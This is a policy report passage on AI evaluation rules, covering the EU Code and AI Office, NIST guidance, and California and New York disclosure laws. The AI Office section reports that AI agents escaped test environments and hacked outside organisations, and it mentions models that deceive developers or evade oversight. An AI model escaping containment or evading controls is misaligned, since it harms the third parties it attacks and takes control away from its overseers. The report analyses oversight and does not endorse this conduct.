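The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, took one model from each of eight developers and compared what the developer had published about it with Appendix 3.2 of the Code, the part on elicitation. It found relevant techniques in the reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and entered "Not Mentioned" for the other five.

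Anthropic reported the most varied techniques for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its testers gave the model tools such as a code editor, rewrote prompts after studying failures, and used "helpful-only" versions trained without the usual refusals. In one virology test, they counted five attempts as a success if any one of them worked. OpenAI allowed GPT-5 twelve attempts at hacking challenges, and Google allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. In tests of machine-learning research, Google divided about 32 hours of work into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours.

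A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets at each challenge. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try, its chance of at least one success is 41% with five attempts, 72% with twelve and over 99% with fifty. A score is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the number of attempts, and publishing that number is a real improvement on what Harrow AI did.

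The comparison says much less about whether the Code caused any of this, as the release dates show.

| Model | Release | Developer signed the safety chapter | Elicitation in published reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | No | Not mentioned |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | No | Not mentioned |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | Several techniques |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned |
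| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | Several techniques |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Yes | Several techniques |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | No | Not mentioned |

All of the four signatories except xAI reported elicitation, and none of the non-signatories did. But Google reported it for a model released before the duties applied. Each company also appears only once in the table, so the table can't show whether any of them changed. Earlier documents suggest that the leaders changed little. For GPT-5, OpenAI said it applied custom training, scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out long tasks) and prompting where relevant, but didn't specify which tests used which technique. It made a similarly general statement in its December 2024 system card for an earlier model, o1.

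The Code requires testers to match the misusers in the company's own scenarios, but companies rarely publish those scenarios in enough detail for a reader to check whether the testers did.

### The AI Office's first requests

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on companies' cooperation. The Decoder reported that when the Commission wanted access to the newest models in May 2026, OpenAI approached it with an offer, but cooperation with Anthropic was more difficult. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

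The first requests went out later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama mentions.

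Accounts also differ on whether companies had to reply. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but also explains that recipients don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system (a product such as a chatbot), although they can be fined for a misleading answer. Requests to providers of general-purpose models fall under a different article, and by Mondaq's reading a provider that ignores one risks the maximum fine. All the companies replied, according to Virkkunen.

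More than 30 companies received requests. Some of these concerned copyright and training data, and the Commission has not published the list of companies that received the safety questions. According to Nemko Digital, a testing and certification business, the safety questions covered protection against theft of a model by people or other AI systems, the access companies give external evaluators, what companies do about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen later said that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

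The question about recommendations is a good test of uptake. Harrow AI's lawyers could write a policy on external evaluation in a week, but they would struggle to list outsiders' recommendations and the engineers' response to each, unless outsiders had tested the model.

Serious incidents had given these questions some urgency. In mid-July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) built on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin recounts that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily,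 but that the AI Office judged these insufficient.

It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents. Constantin reports that some lawyers think its research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It seems to offer less protection if the escaped model was already on the market. A company that could not contain a model in testing may also have trouble showing that it properly assessed the risks before release.

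On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Three days later, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had corrected their practices (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen said the AI Office was still analysing the replies to the August requests.

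By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines or formal proceedings against any provider under these duties. The October reports of an "investigation" probably used the word loosely, since in November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### Other reasons for the changes

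Voluntary promises are the strongest rival explanation for why safety frameworks exist. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a meeting of governments and AI companies, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues link all twelve frameworks they scored to the Seoul summit. The Code can't explain why Meta has a framework, because Meta published it a week before the Paris summit and refused to sign the Code five months later.

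American state law also overlaps with the Code. OpenAI's new governance framework addresses both the Code and California's law, under which the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking a framework it has published. OpenAI might have written most of the document even if only California's law had applied, though probably not the part on manipulation.

Customers may also have influenced what developers changed, but their influence is hard to separate from the law's. OpenAI offers system cards and other documentation to business customers who are preparing for the AI Act. If a bank asks for a system card because its lawyers are worried about the Act, the demand comes from both the customer and the law.

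The incidents of summer 2026 led to the quickest changes. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies were responding to failures in their own test environments and would have had reason to act without any European law, though fear of the regulator could have contributed, since the Commission's new powers also took effect in August. Anthropic's response immediately reduced external testing, which the Code is meant to encourage.

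The Act probably affected how the two companies reported the incidents. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies told the Commission before going public. Without the duty to report serious incidents, two Californian companies would have had little reason to brief the Commission so early. But the reporting was incomplete. Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

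The usual comparison, between companies that signed the Code and companies that did not, works poorly for separating these causes because the Act binds both groups. If Meta improved its testing, the Act could be the reason even though Meta rejected the Code. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those with mature safety teams may have been more likely to do so.

Comparing models from before and after August 2025 has a different weakness, because newer models are more capable and a developer has more reason to run demanding hacking tests on a model that might pass them. A fairer comparison would use two models of similar ability from the same company, one released shortly before that date and one shortly after. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) dates from the month before the duties began and provides a baseline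 for companies' policies. Repeating that exercise with documents from 2026 would show which of the Code's measures had become more common since then.

### What stays in unpublished reports

Even a careful comparison of public documents would miss the best evidence, which is in the Model Reports that companies send to the AI Office. Outsiders could not distinguish a company that had doubled its testing effort since 2025 without changing its system cards from one that had published an impressive card but sent the AI Office a Model Report full of gaps.

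The AI Office now has more information, but it still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers make important decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For a model like Tarn's, it might record why the company ran its uplift study with 200 volunteers and stopped there.

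In November 2026, civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. In Uuk's summary, they wrote that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Verification would take staff as well as legal powers, and according to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety.

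## NIST guidance on generative AI and on misuse risk

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. Its most detailed federal advice for AI developers is voluntary and comes from NIST, a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and standards.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress had asked for it in a law of 2020. The work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. It is meant for anyone who builds or uses AI, so a hospital buying scheduling software can use it as well as a company training a large model. It has four functions:

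- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible for risk.
- Map: work out where the system will be used, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test for the risks and track them.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

Under the framework's Measure function, each organisation chooses its own tests, so a developer could follow the framework without running any of the dangerous-capability evaluations expected under the EU Code.

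### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to one setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and numbered AI 600-1, does this for systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents with confidence;
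3. dangerous, violent or hateful content;
4. leaks of personal data;
5. environmental impacts;
6. harmful bias and homogenisation;
7. poor arrangements between people and AI, such as over-reliance or emotional attachment;
8. damage to information integrity, including large disinformation campaigns;
9. weaker information security, including automated hacking;
10. infringement of intellectual property;
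11. obscene, degrading or abusive content;
12. untraceable components from other suppliers.

NIST's profile omits loss of human control, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had some empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

The profile contains more than 200 suggested actions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each is a sentence or two in a table, with a code linking it to part of the framework and a list of the risks it addresses. For example, GV-1.3-003 is the third action under part 1.3 of Govern. It suggests that developers of highly capable models plan, before development, how they will periodically test for weapons-related and hacking abilities. The idea comes from research on dangerous-capability evaluations, which OpenAI, Anthropic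 and Google DeepMind were already running.

Another suggested action is to red-team a model to see whether it reveals samples of its training data. In a 2021 paper, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already extracted hundreds of memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2. A third action lists attacks to test against, including data poisoning, membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model reads). Security researchers had described data poisoning and membership inference years before ChatGPT existed. The action covers a decade of their papers in one sentence, so it is a useful checklist for a newcomer but gives no help with running the tests.

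### The misuse-risk guidance

NIST's guidance on deliberate misuse is much closer to safety research. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released a first draft in July 2024 and a longer second draft in January 2025. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of AI 800-1, lists seven objectives, with suggested practices for each and examples of records that would show a developer had carried them out.

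The first objective is to identify possible misuse before training the model. Developers forecast the new model's abilities from "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar abilities. They then write threat profiles, which cover who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model would help with each task, and the harm itself. For a gang planning to hold a hospital's computers to ransom, the tasks might include finding a flaw in the software, writing code to exploit it and spreading through the network. For biological and chemical weapons, NIST suggests separate profiles for an organised violent group, a trained scientist acting alone and an amateur with few resources.

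Developers next estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that from existing tools. Tarn estimated the yearly chance of an attack at 0.2% without the model and 0.36% with it, so the marginal risk was 0.16 percentage points. With this comparison, a developer avoids blaming its model for information that any search engine would find. But NIST counts existing AI models among the existing tools, so if five companies in turn each release a model that adds 0.05 points to the previous total, every release looks minor, although together they have added 0.25 points.

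The second objective is to plan safeguards for the expected abilities, and the third is to protect the model from theft "if necessary". This qualifier allows for developers who publish their models for anyone to download. Under the guidance, a company that relies on secrecy to prevent misuse should develop the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

The fourth objective is to measure misuse risk before release. NIST suggests starting with automated tests that need few resources and moving to more intensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should get the best performance they can from the model, through prompting, extra software or further training. If criminals could put in more effort than the testers did, the testers should allow for that when they interpret the results. The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to put as much effort into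 testing as the misusers in the signatories' own scenarios would.

Many of the tasks that matter most are too dangerous to test directly, so testers need proxies. NIST ranks tasks by how closely they resemble the misuse:

| Type of task | Example |
|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system |
| Safe proxy | Helping someone make a harmless agent similar to a dangerous one |
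| Subtask | One especially difficult laboratory step |
| Similar skills | Ordinary use of the model in biology laboratories |
| Simpler task | Science questions much easier than the real work |

Testing a model on a simpler task is useful mainly when the model fails, because it then probably cannot do the harder task either. Such tests were already becoming less useful in biology when NIST wrote the draft. State-of-the-art models often matched human experts on the simpler tasks, so passing no longer distinguished a dangerous model from a safe one.

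NIST also wants developers to have red teams attack the safeguards. These teams should have relevant expertise, independence from the developer and a clearly defined goal. If a team has less time than a real attacker would, developers could give it extra access to the model to compensate. On this point, the draft cites a 2024 paper in which Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers cannot audit it rigorously.

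The last three objectives cover the release decision, monitoring and disclosure. A developer that cannot adequately manage the risk should consider changing or delaying the release. It should also consider leaving a margin of safety for tricks that users discover later. Like the Code, the guidance doesn't specify how large the margin should be. For the period after release, NIST recommends a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test the model in good faith. This recommendation also comes from a named paper, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. The references for the advice to publish evaluation results include OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and an Anthropic model card, so here the guidance followed what leading developers were already doing.

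### Two drafts and no final version

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute responded by adding an appendix on measurement methods, including the types of task above, and two long appendices, one on cyber misuse and one on chemical and biological misuse. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the advice for open models and added suggestions for other businesses, such as cloud providers and app stores.

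Some of this responded to industry complaints. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, had asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST did not do so, but it acknowledged in a footnote to the second draft that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Safety advocates were also at least partly satisfied. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the wider guidance for the supply chain.

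NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump took office and revoked the executive order on which the document was partly based. The comment period still ran until 15 March, and in June the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guidance as active as of August 2025. But NIST's March 2026 presentation of its evaluation guidelines to an advisory committee listed AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, and not AI 800-1 (NIST, 2026). NIST appears to have left AI 800-1 as a draft without formally replacing it.

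### Evaluation guidance since 2025

CAISI's newer documents give guidance on good measurement that applies to any risk. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers can still contribute directly to such documents by commenting on drafts. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for instance, a group offered CAISI its recent findings on the reliability of AI agents.

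AI 800-3, from February 2026, covers the statistics of test scores. NIST's *New Report* explains that a score can measure two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Harrow AI scored 78% on 300 biology questions. If the model gives the same answer to each question every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 78%. But if the 300 questions are a random sample of all the biology questions that Harrow cares about, the standard error for generalized accuracy is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 300), or about 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 83%.

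CAISI also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a technique common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. CAISI tried it on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods, but it relies on extra assumptions.

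The technique can also distinguish questions that a model fails consistently from those it fails only on some attempts, which an average score cannot do. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of table-reading tasks and a set of logical-fallacy tasks, but their results on individual questions varied more between attempts on the logical-fallacy tasks. This difference matters for misuse because a criminal can try again. A model with an independent 83% chance of success on every attempt will almost certainly succeed within five attempts, but if a model always fails the same 17% of questions, retrying them doesn't help.

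Two other documents have a wider scope. AI 800-4 reviews current practices and challenges in monitoring AI systems after release. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. NIST has also released two outlines for public comment, one on testing and one on documentation. It plans to expand them into full drafts and submit those to standards bodies, which could eventually turn some of this advice into formal standards.

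NIST is also revising the original framework, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and a notice on it describes the new version as still in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The instruction concerns the framework, but similar edits to the Generative AI Profile could affect its entries on information integrity, bias and the environment. They would not affect the entries on weapons and hacking.

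### What happened to one research finding

A suggested action can omit much of the finding it is based on. In OpenAI's uplift study of January 2024, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the 50 biology experts and 0.25 for the 50 students. Neither increase was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the result inconclusive. Around the same time, the research organisation RAND had small teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

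Six months later, the Generative AI Profile reported that research had found "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". NIST concluded that the models of the time did not substantially increase the likelihood of an attack, and it limited this conclusion to the models studied. It did not report effect sizes or sample sizes, so a reader could not tell that the OpenAI study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The related action, GV-1.3-003, does not mention control groups or sample sizes either.

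The second draft of AI 800-1 restored much of the missing detail. It advises developers to recruit enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, match their skills to the threat profile, stop the groups from sharing information, and look closely at the best performers, who may be dangerous even when average performance barely changes. NIST never completed this draft, and the document that it did finalize contains the generic action without these more useful instructions.

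Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a trial of this kind. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and they scored an average of 25% with the internet alone and 63% when they also had the model. Anthropic ran the trial under its own safety framework, so it is weak evidence that NIST's advice changed anything, but it shows that the profile's reassuring summary quickly became outdated.

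### Who uses the guidance

Citations of NIST documents are easy to find. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed two among the security guidance it would follow where appropriate, but both concerned cybersecurity, where NIST's advice is much older and more settled. State laws also refer to NIST, including the Texas statute that protects companies following its framework. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from the international network of government AI testing bodies, refers readers to AI 800-2 for advice on evaluating agents. CAISI represents the United States in that network, so this is not quite an independent endorsement.

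Under NIST's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI systems at the purchasing stage. The agreement does not itself require evaluations to follow AI 800-2, but if federal contracts came to require this, developers would have a commercial reason to use the guidance.

Supporters of voluntary guidance can argue that it gives everyone a common vocabulary. If a bank, a developer and a regulator all mean the same thing by "marginal risk" or "generalized accuracy", they can compare claims. The EU Code shares several ideas with AI 800-1, such as safety margins, realistic elicitation and protection for outside testers. NIST's draft came out six months before the final Code, but both drew on the same research, so the overlap doesn't prove that one influenced the other.

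Critics can reply that the same vocabulary lets a company claim alignment with the guidance without changing its tests. Harrow AI could describe its 300 questions as the cheap first test that AI 800-1 recommends. Its lawyers could call a score of 78% reassuring because it is below the company's own threshold, and conclude that the advice about more expensive tests does not apply. NIST would not check, and the draft allows alternative practices.

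The critics have the better case so far on dangerous-capability testing. Public examples of a developer adding such a test because of AI 600-1 or AI 800-1 are hard to find, and the best-known tests began in the companies' own research or policies. The statistical guidance is less demanding but may be more likely to change practice, because outsiders can check whether a developer has followed it. For example, a buyer who reads Harrow's report can see at once whether the 78% comes with a confidence interval.

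## State laws that require disclosure but no particular method

Federal guidance is voluntary, so the binding American rules on the safety of advanced models come from the states. California and New York have each enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish disclosures and keep to them, without prescribing a particular method.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue (with affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

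The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

Under the codified section in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

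- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased models from theft or tampering;
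- responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff follow these processes;
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

The company must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish a material change within 30 days and justify it.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps taken under the framework. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the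 unredacted version for five years.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

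The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, if somebody is hurt or killed, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company might not have to report an agent that escaped from a test and broke into another firm's servers without injuring anyone.

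The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An evaluator could therefore report that the company had skipped a promised test, which the state has few other ways to learn.

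Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company at the revenue threshold for a large developer, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protection and limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. Another Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a requirement the final law omits.

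### Why a weak test can satisfy the law

If Harrow AI grew large enough for SB 53 to cover it in full, its lawyers would have to add passages on topics such as security and internal use to their forty-page framework, but the engineer could keep the 300 biology questions and the 95% threshold. In its transparency report, Harrow would summarise the test, give the score of 78% and state that no outside evaluators took part. If those statements were true, Harrow would probably have complied with the law.

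Suppose Tarn promises in its framework to run an uplift study for every new flagship model, then skips one to meet a launch date. Tarn would have broken the law, even if its remaining tests were far better than Harrow's. But the fine might not deter it. If the study cost $2 million and a court counted the omission as one violation, Tarn would save at least $1 million by skipping the study, leaving aside legal costs and damage to its reputation.

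The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection against weak tests. If Harrow claimed that its score proved the model could not help anyone make a weapon, the attorney general could call the claim misleading. Harrow could argue in its defence that the claim was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The law allows this defence for misleading statements, but not for breaking the framework itself.

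### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more demanding. It required developers to publish a safety protocol that detailed their testing procedures, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

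The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53, including its thresholds for size and the ten matters in the framework. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each matter | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter |
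| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or another reasonable period the developer specifies | Three months, or another reasonable period the regulator agrees to |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

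New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, funded by the large developers. The office may matter more than the differences in the table because it can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California gave no agency comparable power over the content of frameworks and reports.

Neither state requires an independent audit, unlike Illinois's SB 315.

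### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026, no federal statute pre-empted either state's law.

Opponents of state AI regulation have tried several ways to limit it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted.

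The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Courts have not settled the question. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before a judge ruled.

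Federal pressure may have done more to stop new laws than to remove existing ones. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

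In June 2026, a House draft proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain. On 19 November one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a federal floor instead, which would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Democrats won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans for AI as still unclear.

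### How publishing could change methods, for better or worse

A disclosure law could improve testing by allowing embarrassing comparisons between companies. If one company reports fifty attempts at each hacking challenge and another reports one, journalists and rival researchers can ask the second company why. Weaker companies can also copy from published frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest those frameworks contain plenty worth copying, at least on paper.

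Writing the report may also require new work. A company that has to explain how it manages risks from internal use must assign someone to think about them. Liability adds pressure, because a careful lawyer who reads "we test with state-of-the-art elicitation" in a draft will ask the evaluation team for evidence.

The team could respond by improving its elicitation, but it would be much easier for the lawyer to delete the sentence from the framework. Negligence law already gives lawyers a reason to keep policies vague, and SB 53 strengthens it. "We will run an uplift study with at least 200 participants" could become "we may conduct human studies where appropriate", which is hard to violate. Over time, litigation experts may write the framework instead of the people who understand testing.

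### Evidence from restaurants, factories and hospitals

Some of the best-known evidence that disclosure works comes from Los Angeles County. In January 1998 the county introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows, with an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied inspection scores, restaurant revenues and hospital admissions. They found that scores rose after the cards appeared and that revenues became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

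A reanalysis did not support the health finding. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and found that the state's largest salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway as the outbreak ended. They found the same "effect" when they applied the analysis to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

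The rise in inspection scores is less open to this objection, but higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), an earlier study of over 700,000 inspections in ten places, Ho found that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A. In New York City, a good score poorly predicted how clean the restaurant would be at its next inspection.

The Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel to SB 53, because companies produce the figures themselves. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Larger American factories had to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they released, but the law did not require them to release less. Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995.

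*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first data came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is fairly good evidence that bad publicity changed what some factories did.

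The total fall of 45% is harder to interpret because there are no comparable figures from before the law, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Some of the reported decline also did not reflect lower pollution. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that measured pollution did not always fall as much as companies claimed. Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that stopped reporting because they dropped below the reporting threshold.

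In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Bennear also studied fourteen states that required factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Plants in these states cut their releases more than plants elsewhere. Planning may therefore change practice by itself, which is encouraging for SB 53. However, a factory manager who looks for waste can save money on chemicals, whereas a developer rarely saves money by finding that its model is dangerous.

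Disclosure can also lead people to choose easier cases. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, doctors and hospitals became more likely to operate on healthier patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) concluded that sicker patients fared worse as a result. An AI company could similarly report only the benchmarks on which its model looks safe.

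Scholars who have reviewed many such laws disagree about their value. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that a policy works when people use the information in decisions they already make, such as where to eat, and the disclosing company notices and responds to the change in their behaviour. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are far more pessimistic in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), arguing that mandated disclosure usually fails because people do not read it, cannot understand it or have too many other disclosures to deal with.

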